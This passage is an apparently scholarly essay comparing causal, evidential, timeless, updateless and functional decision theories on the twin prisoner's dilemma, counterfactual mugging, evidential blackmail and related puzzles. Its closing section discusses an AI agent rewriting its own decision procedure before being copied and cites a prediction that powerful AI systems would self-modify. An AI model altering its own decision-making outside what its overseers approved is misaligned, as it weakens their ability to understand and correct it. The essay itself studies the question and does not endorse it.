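An ordinary causal graph does not capture this expectation. Its nodes stand for physical states and events, and its arrows run from causes to effects. If both calculators came from one factory, arrows run from the factory to each calculator and from each calculator to its screen. By a standard rule for such graphs, the two screens should be independent once you know the complete state of both calculators. If each screen is equally likely to show 669186 or 669168, the graph implies a 25 per cent chance that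 the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168.

Nobody would bet that way. You might gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669168. But you would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, even though a 25 per cent chance of winning would make it worth $25.

Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. You cannot observe this node directly, but you can learn its value from anything that does the multiplication, such as a third calculator. He claims that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a hidden common cause, so a graph that treats the result as a common cause gives better predictions. He does not mean that the number exists somewhere and physically acts on the screens. A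 reasoner who saw every logical consequence of its beliefs at once would not need the extra node.

The node stands for a computation, which is a program together with its inputs. The result of multiplication depends on the numbers being multiplied, but 678 × 987 always gives the same result. Two copies of an agent therefore run the same computation only if they have the same program and the same inputs.

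### The TDT calculation

Yudkowsky works through Newcomb's problem in detail, with a predictor that simulates the player. If a second player takes the place of the simulation, the same procedure applies to the clone prisoner's dilemma:

1. Draw the causal graph. Arrows run from the original program to each of the two players, from each player to its act, and from both acts to the agent's payoff.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that both players are running. The agent knows what this computation is but does not yet know its output.
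3. Draw an arrow from the new node to each player's act.
4. Set the new node to "cooperate" and follow the arrows forward. Both players cooperate, and the agent gets 2.
5. Set it to "defect" instead. Both players defect, and the agent gets 1.
6. Since 2 is more than 1, output "cooperate".

The copy goes through the same steps, so both players cooperate. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. The 2009 summary gives the general rule, which is to choose the output *A* that maximises

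Σ P(this computation outputs *A* □→ *Oᵢ* | rest of the universe) × U(*Oᵢ*).

The *Oᵢ* are the possible outcomes, and □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". An agent that tried to predict its copy by simulating it might never finish, because the copy would be simulating the agent in turn. A TDT agent avoids this by supposing each output and tracing what would follow, so it never has to predict its own output before choosing it.

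### Where the two theories cut the graph

A CDT agent could accept the new graph and still defect. Yudkowsky stresses that the graph only describes beliefs, and that using it does not commit anyone to TDT. The CDT agent cuts the arrows into its own act as before, including the new one from the shared computation. Cutting them does not change the computation's output, and the copy's act still depends on that output, so the copy's probability of cooperating stays at *p*.

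The TDT agent makes its change one step further back, at the node for the computation's output, which has no arrows leading into it. The players' shared past explains why they are both running this computation but not what it outputs, just as the factory that made a calculator does not explain why 678 × 987 is 669186.

| | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent sets** | Its own act | The output of the shared computation |
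| **Arrows it removes** | All those into its own act | None, as no arrows lead into the output |
| **What changes as a result** | Its payoff | Both acts and its payoff |
| **Value of cooperating** | 2*p* | 2 |
| **Value of defecting** | 2*p* + 1 | 1 |

The calculator example is a good reason to include the extra node when predicting what will happen, but a causal decision theorist can agree to that and still deny that an agent should choose by setting it.

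One of Yudkowsky's two main arguments for setting it, like Carlsmith's, is that a CDT agent bases its choice on a world it can already see is impossible, whereas a TDT agent learns which of its imagined worlds was impossible only by deciding.

Yudkowsky also counts it in favour of TDT that its followers can check their predictions simply by trying the other option. A CDT agent that expects its copy to defect calculates that cooperating would bring it 0. If it cooperates once out of curiosity, its copy will be curious too, and the agent will get 2. A TDT agent that tried defecting would get 1, as it had calculated.

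He also gives a causal decision theorist's answer, which is that a proper test of an act should change only the act. For example, someone could reach into one room and press the "cooperate" button without affecting the other player. If both players were going to defect, the one whose button was pressed gets 0, as CDT implies.

Neither experiment can settle the dispute, because each changes what its own side thinks an agent should imagine changing. The curious agent is more like an agent making up its mind, because its change of act comes from its own program rather than from outside intervention. This favours TDT only if the source of an act matters when evaluating it, which a causal decision theorist denies.

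### The difference from evidential decision theory

Against an exact copy, TDT and EDT give the same values, 2 and 1. They differ when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's reasoning. In Yudkowsky's example, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and often die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew die, compared with 99 per cent of those who do not. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent.

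Someone who decides to chew gum learns that she probably has the gene. On a simple version of EDT, this is bad enough news that she should not chew. In the TDT graph, the gene can influence which decision procedure a person has, but no arrow runs from the output of that procedure to the gene. Setting the output to "chew" lowers her risk without changing the probability that she has the gene, so on TDT she should chew.

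A copy's act, by contrast, depends on the computation's output. TDT thus agrees with CDT about chewing the gum and with EDT about cooperating with the copy. Some defenders of EDT say that their theory also recommends chewing, because the agent can notice her urge to chew and so already has the bad news before she decides. But Yudkowsky points out that proponents of this defence say it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis was right that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem, the defence should also lead to defection against a copy.

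### The later formula

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, also has the agent choose the output of its decision procedure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an FDT agent facing its twin recognizes that both are following the same course of reasoning, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, depending on how that reasoning ends. The agent prefers that both cooperate, so its reasoning ends in cooperation.

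Their formulas for CDT and FDT differ in two places:

- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

E is an expected value, V is the agent's payoff, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *P* is the agent's probabilities, and *G* is its graph. "Do" means setting a node's value and following the arrows forward. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a node for the output of FDT when it runs on these inputs. For FDT, the graph must contain logical links as well as causal ones, though nobody yet has a general method for finding the logical links.

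A model with a node for the result of using that model is somewhat circular. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The agent needs a name for the node but not its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

The other difference between CDT and FDT is how they treat the observation *x*. A CDT agent takes *x* as a fact about the world and drops the possibilities that conflict with it. An FDT agent uses *x* to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and keeps the other possibilities in the calculation. This treatment of observations is the distinctive idea of UDT. In the clone prisoner's dilemma, neither player observes anything relevant before it moves, so only the choice of node matters.

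### Dai's updateless theory

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code *S*. The algorithm receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and everything it has sensed, and must return an output *Y*. To choose the output, the reader should ask what difference it would make if *S*, given *X*, returned *Y* rather than some other output *Z*. Running *S* to find the answer doesn't help, because the problem is to decide what *S* should be.

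Some of the differences are purely mathematical. Any program that calls *S* with input *X* will receive *Y*. So will a program that calls some other routine, if that routine always gives the same output as *S*. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program, with *S* running somewhere inside it. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in has a list of candidate programs, *P₁*, *P₂* and so on, and a utility function U over the ways they might all run. For each possible *Y*, it forms a probability distribution P*_Y* over the combined histories ⟨*E₁*, *E₂*, …⟩. It then returns the *Y* with the highest value of

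Σ P*_Y*(⟨*E₁*, *E₂*, …⟩) × U(⟨*E₁*, *E₂*, …⟩).

These probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he assumes and does not specify.

In these terms, the clone prisoner's dilemma is a program that calls *S* with input *X* twice, once for each player, and looks up the payoffs. Both calls return the same output, so each player gets 2 if *S* returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". The agent again compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Because the two players' payoffs are always equal, the agent cooperates whichever player's payoff its utility function counts, so it doesn't need to care about the copy.

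Dai's way of working out what depends on a choice is closer to EDT than Yudkowsky's is. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky alters a node in a graph, whereas Dai hopes to find a way to condition on an output under uncertainty about logic, much as EDT conditions on an act. For exact copies with the same input, both approaches compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

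The theory is "updateless" because Dai's algorithm keeps its original probabilities after receiving *X*, whereas a Bayesian reasoner would discard every world in which it does not receive *X* and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Dai's algorithm can ignore a program that never calls *S* with *X* and is not otherwise affected by the output, but only because the choice of *Y* makes no difference to how that program runs.

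An updateless agent often makes the same choice as one that updates. Dai imagines an agent that must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored on accuracy. If the first ball is red, answering 4/9 for the second draw scores best on average. An agent that updated on the first draw would also answer 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

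### Choosing a whole policy

In Dai's original version of UDT, the agent chooses one output for the input it has received. In 2010 he described a case in which this fails. Two copies of an agent receive different labels, say 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B. They share a goal, which they achieve only if they choose differently.

The copy with label 1 considers what would follow if its program returned A on that label. This depends on what the program returns on label 2, which is a separate computation because the input is different. Nothing favours A over B, so the copy finds them equally good. If it breaks ties by taking the earlier letter, the other copy does too, so both choose A and fail. They would succeed if each began with the right belief about the program's output on the other label, but the coordination would then come from that belief, which the theory gives them no way to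 reach.

Dai's solution is for the agent to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation it might make. Each of the two labels can go with A or B, so there are four policies, and two of them achieve the goal. If both copies work through the same list and take the first successful policy, both will choose "A for label 1, B for label 2". Each copy then does the act assigned to its own label. LessWrong calls the original version UDT 1.0 and the revised one UDT 1.1.

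The same problem can arise with one agent and a simulation. In a case from LessWrong, the agent sees how a coin has landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent is 80 per cent confident that it would have asked for $10 in the other case. It values asking for $10 at $8 and asking for $20 at $4, so it asks for $10. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies and asks for $20 however the coin lands.

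Cooperating would still be the best policy in the copy game with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 if the copies had labels. If an agent is equally likely to receive either label, cooperating on both is worth 2, cooperating on one and defecting on the other is worth 1.5 on average, and defecting on both is worth 1.

The verdict does change in the game with the $1,000,000 prize for a lone defector. Before the agent knows its label, its best policy is to defect on one label and cooperate on the other, which is worth $500,000 on average. But the copy that cooperates gets nothing, and if it reconsidered after seeing its label, while the other copy still defected, it would prefer to defect too and get $1. The policy therefore works only if the agent sticks to it after learning its label.

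### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case of this kind comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks you for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and you will never receive the $10,000. Nesov stipulates that paying has no other effect in reality.

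A UDT agent pays because, even after seeing tails, it still gives heads a weight of one half and knows that Omega's prediction on heads depends on its output on tails. Dai checks this with a short program that starts the agent with $100 and runs the game for both results of the toss. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always ends with $100. The difference is again $4,950. UDT 1.0 is enough here because only the output on tails matters.

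CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, but TDT's answer is less clear. Yudkowsky's formula holds the rest of the universe fixed, and if that includes the fact that the coin landed tails, outputting "pay" only loses $100. The output still determines what Omega would have predicted, but that affects the agent's winnings only if the coin landed heads, and the agent knows it didn't. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer "seems undefined". It adds that Yudkowsky recommended paying if Omega makes the offer repeatedly, since that raises the chance of winning $10,000 in a later round. A CDT agent could pay for the same reason. In his 2009 summary, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

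Whether paying is rational is as controversial as anything in Newcomb's problem. Those who would pay judge a choice by the policy it belongs to, and the policy of paying was an excellent bet. Those who would refuse see no reason to honour a bet they never made and have already lost. The two sides disagree about whether the agent should keep counting a possibility that it knows did not happen. Both can agree that Omega's prediction matches the agent's output, so their dispute is not about logical dependence.

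### Which part the copy game needs

UDT combines logical dependence with choosing a policy as if one had not yet observed anything. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two. They add a node to the causal graph for the rule that determines each variable, so the agent's policy has its own node above the node for its act. In their version of the copy game, a compiler turns the players' identical source code into a policy for each of them.

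One can imagine changing the agent's policy in two ways. A physical change would alter only the agent's compiled code. The twin's policy would stay the same, because the two policies are linked only by their common cause, the source code. A logical change would alter what the source code compiles to everywhere, so the twin's policy would change too. An agent using causal decision theory imagines the physical change, while one using functional decision theory imagines the logical change. An agent using evidential decision theory imagines neither and treats its choice as evidence.

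Each type of theory can be "updateful", where the agent chooses an act given its observations, or updateless, where it chooses a policy without conditioning on them. MacDermott and colleagues note that an updateless theory needs both changes, since an agent that chose a policy while still conditioning on its observation would normally act the same way as an updateful one.

They compare the six resulting theories on several problems, including the twin prisoner's dilemma and a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In the latter, the predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. These are the verdicts when the agent does see it full:

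| | Twin game, updateful | Twin game, updateless | Transparent boxes, updateful | Transparent boxes, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Two-box | One-box |
| **Causal** | Defect | Defect | Two-box | One-box |
| **Functional** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Two-box | One-box |

Whether a theory is updateless determines its choice when the boxes are transparent, but makes no difference in the twin game. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the same holds for a twin version of any normal-form game, which is a game where each player makes a single choice without observing anything first. A policy in such a game is just an act, and an updateless agent has no information to set aside. A CDT agent that becomes updateless therefore still defects against its twin, because its policy has no physical effect on the twin's.

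If cooperation in the clone prisoner's dilemma is rational, that supports logical dependence over causal dependence. It is not evidence for or against updatelessness, because someone could consistently cooperate with a copy and refuse to pay Omega. The copy game also does not favour logical dependence over EDT, since an EDT agent cooperates without any logical links in its graph. The case for preferring logical dependence to EDT has to come from problems such as the gum example. MacDermott and colleagues are not sure that those problems are well defined, and they suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

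## What ties the two choices together, and copies that are only similar

An EDT agent can cooperate with its copy without knowing anything about a shared computation, because it needs only the probability that the copy will cooperate if the agent does. TDT, UDT and FDT agents instead consider what would follow if their decision procedure gave a particular output. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so every other output they consider is mathematically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from an impossible assumption.

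### Supposing that a function had another output

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the difficulty formally. Suppose a deterministic decision function *f* faces a problem *x*, and *f*(*x*) = *b*. To find out that *b* is the best act, the agent must compare it with some other act *c*, so it must work out what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c*. But *f*(*x*) = *c* is mathematically impossible, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible.

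Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with 6288 + 1048, which is 7336. If the sum were 3159 instead, it seems natural to say that every working calculator would show 3159, and the copy game requires no more than this. But it is unclear whether 6288 + 1049 would then be 3160 or still 7337, and either answer breaks some rule of arithmetic. An agent that supposes a different output for its decision function faces similar questions about every other fact connected with that output.

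Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of imagining something just as odd, a working calculator that shows 3159 when the sum is 7336. A causal decision theorist could answer that the imagined calculator is broken, which is at least possible.

They admit that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is the "main drawback" of FDT compared with CDT. Ideally, an FDT agent could take any logical sentence and work out how probable everything else would be if it were true. They do not know how to define this operation, so their formula starts from a graph that already contains the logical links. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer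 a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ, and people answer these fairly well.

The agent cannot avoid the impossibility by supposing that it used a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this approach for Newcomb's problem, and their reasoning also applies to the copy game. If the agent imagines replacing only its own function, the copy still uses the actual one, so the copy's act stays the same. To keep the two acts matched, the agent must imagine that the function they both use behaves differently, which is again impossible.

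Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that uses proofs instead of a graph. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a policy that provably leads to that outcome if the agent's algorithm outputs it. It outputs the first such policy it finds. In the copy game, it would find no proof that either act brings 3, but would then find a proof that cooperating brings 2. The proof itself would establish that the other player runs the same algorithm. No real computer could run this procedure in full, because the procedure requires always being able to tell whether a proof exists.

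The procedure also has a logical flaw. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", in a setting where "High" would bring 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. Because one can prove that the program does not output "Med", one can also prove that *if* it outputs "Med", it gets 3, so the procedure may pick "Med" as the best policy. This cannot happen when the procedure evaluates its own output, because if it proved that it would not output a policy, it would then output that policy, which is a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand such "if" statements.

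### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published some of his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he has three specific worries.

His first point concerns proof by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. An FDT agent that reasons this way about an output it does not give can conclude both that its copy would defect and that its copy would cooperate. This weakens the comparison with mathematicians. They can explore the consequences of a conjecture because they do not know whether it is true, and they abandon it once they reach a contradiction. An FDT agent needs a supposition that stays usable even if someone could prove it false.

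The second worry is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. While supposing that its function gives a different output, the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function does not give that output. The agent is then certain of some premises and also certain that something they entail is false, which breaks the ordinary rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

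Schwarz's third worry is about how much else changes when an agent supposes that its decision function gives a different output. Unlike an act, a fact about a function has no particular place or time. Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem *P* and another in problem *P′*. It is unclear whether the agent can imagine a different recommendation in *P* while holding the one in *P′* fixed. If it can't, it may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

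Schwarz asks why the agent does not suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. This supposition is not contradictory, because agents of each kind are possible. But to conclude that it should cooperate with a copy, the agent must hold fixed that the other player is its copy, so that the other player's character varies with its own. A causalist would instead hold the other player's character fixed, so the suggestion avoids the contradiction without settling the original dispute.

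### Conditional probability as the link

The alternative is to use conditional probabilities, as EDT does. As far as an undecided agent knows, it may choose either act, so it never has to suppose something it knows to be impossible.

However, the method depends on why the agent is unsure what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse the agent's choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so the agent takes the $1, and its belief about itself turns out to be correct.

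The same thing could happen in the copy game. Suppose an EDT agent is nearly certain that it will defect, and thinks that only a fault in its own hardware could make it cooperate. Cooperating would then be evidence of a fault, not evidence that the copy will cooperate. The agent expects about 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects. EDT favours cooperation only if the agent's uncertainty is about the reasoning it shares with its copy.

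Some functional decision theorists hope to combine the two approaches by conditioning on the output of the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has yet defined conditional probabilities that work when the logical sentence is false. Soares and Fallenstein add that such a theory may bring back EDT's difficulty with zero-probability acts.

### What EDT may cost elsewhere

Since EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, its opponents look for other problems in which it recommends a bad choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, argues that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to a decision, while CDT dismisses some that are relevant.

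The standard example is the smoking lesion, Joyce's case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. The cancer kills 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000. It therefore refrains, giving up $1,000 without lowering its risk of cancer, while CDT and FDT agents smoke.

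Evidentialists can reply, as in the gum example, that an agent that notices its desire to smoke already has the bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reply and add that the example is unfair to EDT, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, and so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that the reply does not cover, which they call evidential blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal. She then messages the agent to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts it will pay, or there is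 a scandal and she predicts it will refuse. In the message she explains all this without revealing which case holds.

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. Knowing its own desires doesn't help, since no hidden desire connects its choice with the scandal. The average losses follow from the figures:

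| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that pays** | Gets the message, loses $100m | No message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
| **Agent that refuses** | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150m | $0.6m |

Whether the agent pays makes no difference to whether there is a scandal. A CDT agent sees this and refuses.

An evidentialist could defend paying. Among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose less than those that refuse. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. The averages in the table also include cases in which no message arrives, and an agent that has received one knows it is not in those cases. An evidentialist who finds this defence unconvincing can adopt updateless EDT, which favours refusing because, before any message arrives, the agent's policy is no evidence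 about the scandal. The example is therefore stronger evidence against combining conditional probabilities with updating than against conditional probabilities themselves.

Another evidentialist reply is that such cases hardly ever occur. Ahmed examines the supposedly realistic ones in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed rejects most of them and keeps only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither EDT's answer nor CDT's is obviously wrong. Evidential blackmail is far-fetched for a human victim, but less so for a program whose source code someone else can read, which is the kind of agent that concerns Soares and Fallenstein.

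Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that condition on their own outputs as logical facts. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it because the agent's own logic is inconsistent. The logic is consistent, so crossing would be safe. But the agent can use a theorem about self-reference to prove that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up, so it doesn't cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes using some kind of counterfactual, causal or logical, as an easy way to pass this test.

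### How alike the players must be

Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent might find itself in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice 90 per cent of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the other player's act matches the agent's, whichever act the agent chooses. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an EDT agent computes

- cooperate: 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*
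- defect: 1*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*

Cooperating is better when 4*q* > 3, which gives the same threshold of 0.75 as Lewis's formula. At *q* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At *q* = 0.7, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6. A CDT agent defects in both cases.

With Lewis's dollar payoffs, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*q* and defecting 1,000*q* + 1,001,000(1 − *q*), so the threshold falls to 0.5005. At *q* = 0.9, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000.

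The thresholds differ because the payoffs determine how much a match is worth compared with a mismatch. If the acts match, the agent gains *R* − *P* by cooperating. If they differ, it loses *T* − *S*. Cooperating is better when

*q* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)].

With the small payoffs, cooperating gains 1 in a match and loses 3 in a mismatch, so cooperating is better only if a match is more than three times as likely as a mismatch. With the dollar payoffs, the gain is $999,000 and the loss is $1,001,000, so the probability of a match need only be slightly above one half. That probability must exceed one half in any prisoner's dilemma, because *T* − *S* is larger than *R* − *P*.

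The probability of a match given each act matters, not how often the players match overall. Two strangers who nearly always cooperate will usually match, but if one of them defected, the other would probably still cooperate.

An FDT agent can reach the same values if its graph contains the right link. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their graph, the opponent's act depends on the agent's algorithm and a random variable. Setting the algorithm's output to "cooperate" then gives the opponent an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. They do not know how an agent could find such a graph in general, for instance when the opponent's program is disguised or written in another language.

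### Two agents with slightly different reasoning

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, argues that two real FDT agents would usually lack such a link. Its model has four assumptions:

1. Real agents only approximate the ideal theory, for example by sampling or by using rules of thumb. Each does what the ideal theory recommends with some probability.
2. Two agents approximate it in different ways, so they compute different functions, and each function has its own node in the graph.
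3. Both nodes depend on a node for the ideal theory.
4. Given what the ideal theory recommends, the two agents' outputs are independent.

An agent that uses logical counterfactuals sets the output of its own approximation. The other agent's output does not depend on it, so the other agent is equally likely to cooperate either way, and defecting is again better by 1. An agent that uses conditional probabilities treats its own output as evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and so of what the other agent will do.

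Suppose each agent follows the ideal theory 95 per cent of the time and at first thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. The probability that their choices match is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. That is above 0.75, so the conditional agent cooperates. If each followed the ideal theory only 85 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.745 and the conditional agent would defect.

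According to the post, this evidence survives only if nothing "screens off" one output from the other. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the agent already knows that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. Its own output then gives it no further evidence about the other agent, which will cooperate with a probability of 95 per cent either way. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.9 and defecting 2.9, so the conditional agent defects too. A sophisticated agent may well know what the ideal theory recommends, because the twin prisoner's dilemma is a standard example with a well-known answer.

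The post's argument also applies only to some kinds of similarity. If the other player's program is a noisy version of the agent's own, its output depends on the agent's, and the logical link survives the noise. The post accepts this for a predictor that approximates the agent. The link disappears when both players are noisy versions of something else. Here are the verdicts with the small payoffs, if the acts match with probability 0.9 in the two imperfect cases:

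| Other player | Causal | Logical counterfactual | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Noisy version of the agent** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Separate approximation of the same ideal** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

One objection is that the prisoner's dilemma is so simple that both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in this game and approximate it only in harder ones. The post replies that both agents would then have to separate easy problems from hard ones at exactly the same point. It requires this because it treats each node as a whole table of recommendations, so a difference in one entry breaks the link everywhere. That seems too strict, because in Dai's theory only the output for a particular input matters. Two programs that give the same answer in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore be linked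 in that game, whatever they do in others.

*functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, also on LessWrong, shows how an agent might establish such a link. The agent sits in a red room and its twin in a blue one. The agent assumes that FDT cooperates in its own situation through some series of steps. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout those steps gives another valid series, so FDT must cooperate in the twin's situation too. The same reasoning applies to defecting, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. A proof that translation never changes a program's behaviour would deal with differences of notation in a similar way. These proofs work for differences that cannot affect the answer, but not for two agents that make different errors.

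A more general reply is that logical nodes are only tools for predicting what follows from a decision, so an agent could use one node for two slightly different programs whenever this predicts well enough. But to know when it does, the agent would need to know how strongly the programs' outputs are correlated, and the conditional approach uses that information directly.

The post considers a related fix, in which each agent chooses as though it were setting the output of the ideal theory, because it knows the other agent is approximating the same theory. If the approximations were accurate enough, both agents would cooperate. The post questions whether such an agent really affects the other's choice or only pretends to. If it is pretending, it has no obvious reason not to defect.

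Deciding by conditional probabilities does not guarantee cooperation either. The post describes a hypothetical case in which two developers give their AI systems slightly different starting principles and leave them to improve on their own. By the time the systems meet, they may reason so differently that neither one's choice is good evidence of the other's.

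## Self-modification before the copy is made

Some defenders of CDT think that a CDT agent that knows it is about to be copied can find a good reason to make itself cooperate by considering only causes and effects. They therefore see no need to work out how an agent could reason about outputs that its program will never give.

Critics object that CDT agents get 1 against their copies while cooperators get 2. Defenders of CDT reply that a CDT agent that expects the game and can rewrite itself beforehand will do so, because CDT recommends it, and will then get 2 as well. An agent that does not expect the game, or cannot rewrite itself, lacks that opportunity. They argue that it would be unfair to blame CDT for this, since a theory of choice only ranks the acts available to an agent. On this view, the copy game is a reason to want the ability to commit oneself, but not a reason to give up CDT.

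Choosing a procedure for making decisions is itself a decision, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed. Soares and Fallenstein, who cite him, ask whether programmers could therefore let an intelligent system repair its own procedure. They think this would remove many of CDT's faults, but not all. It does work when the agent changes itself before anyone copies it.

### One change, two acts

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that will soon be copied and then face its copy. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite its decision procedure. If it doesn't, the copy will also be a CDT agent, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. So by CDT's own standard, the agent should stop using CDT before it is copied. It should even give up some of its payoff for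 the chance to do so, as long as it gives up less than 1.

By rewriting its program before the copy is made, the agent causes both players' acts in the ordinary sense, because both players get their program from the rewritten one. Similarly, fixing a spelling mistake in a letter also fixes it in the photocopy only if the correction is made before copying.

Lewis's formula gives the same answer. Before the copying, the agent is confident of a dependency hypothesis on which both players will cooperate if it rewrites itself and defect if it does not. During the game, it takes seriously only hypotheses on which the copy's move stays the same whatever the agent does. The agent uses the same formula both times, but the results differ because it can influence the copy's move only before the copying. It never has to suppose anything impossible or treat its act as evidence.

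Soares and Fallenstein generalise the result to show that whenever a CDT agent foresees a situation in which CDT will do badly, it has a causal reason to change itself first. The LessWrong post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* goes further and predicts that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it.

Philosophers call a decision rule self-recommending if its followers behave in one of the ways that the rule itself ranks best. A rule that favours its own replacement fails this test, but Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that a rule can fail for harmless reasons. An agent may expect to forget something important or to acquire different values. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go there and not drink, but she should stay at home if she expects to give in. In such cases,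 the fault lies in the later self's information, values or willpower.

None of these excuses applies in the copy game. The agent expects to know just as much when it plays, to want the same thing, and to follow CDT perfectly. Meacham regards a failure under these conditions as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the failure to drift in CDT's "optimization target", their term for an agent's preferences combined with its way of working out what would happen if it acted. The preferences stay the same, but as time passes the causal comparison covers less of what happens, and the earlier self has a reason to prevent this.

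### What the agent would write

An agent that can write any program has more options than "CDT" and "cooperate", and the payoffs let us extend Soares and Fallenstein's comparison.

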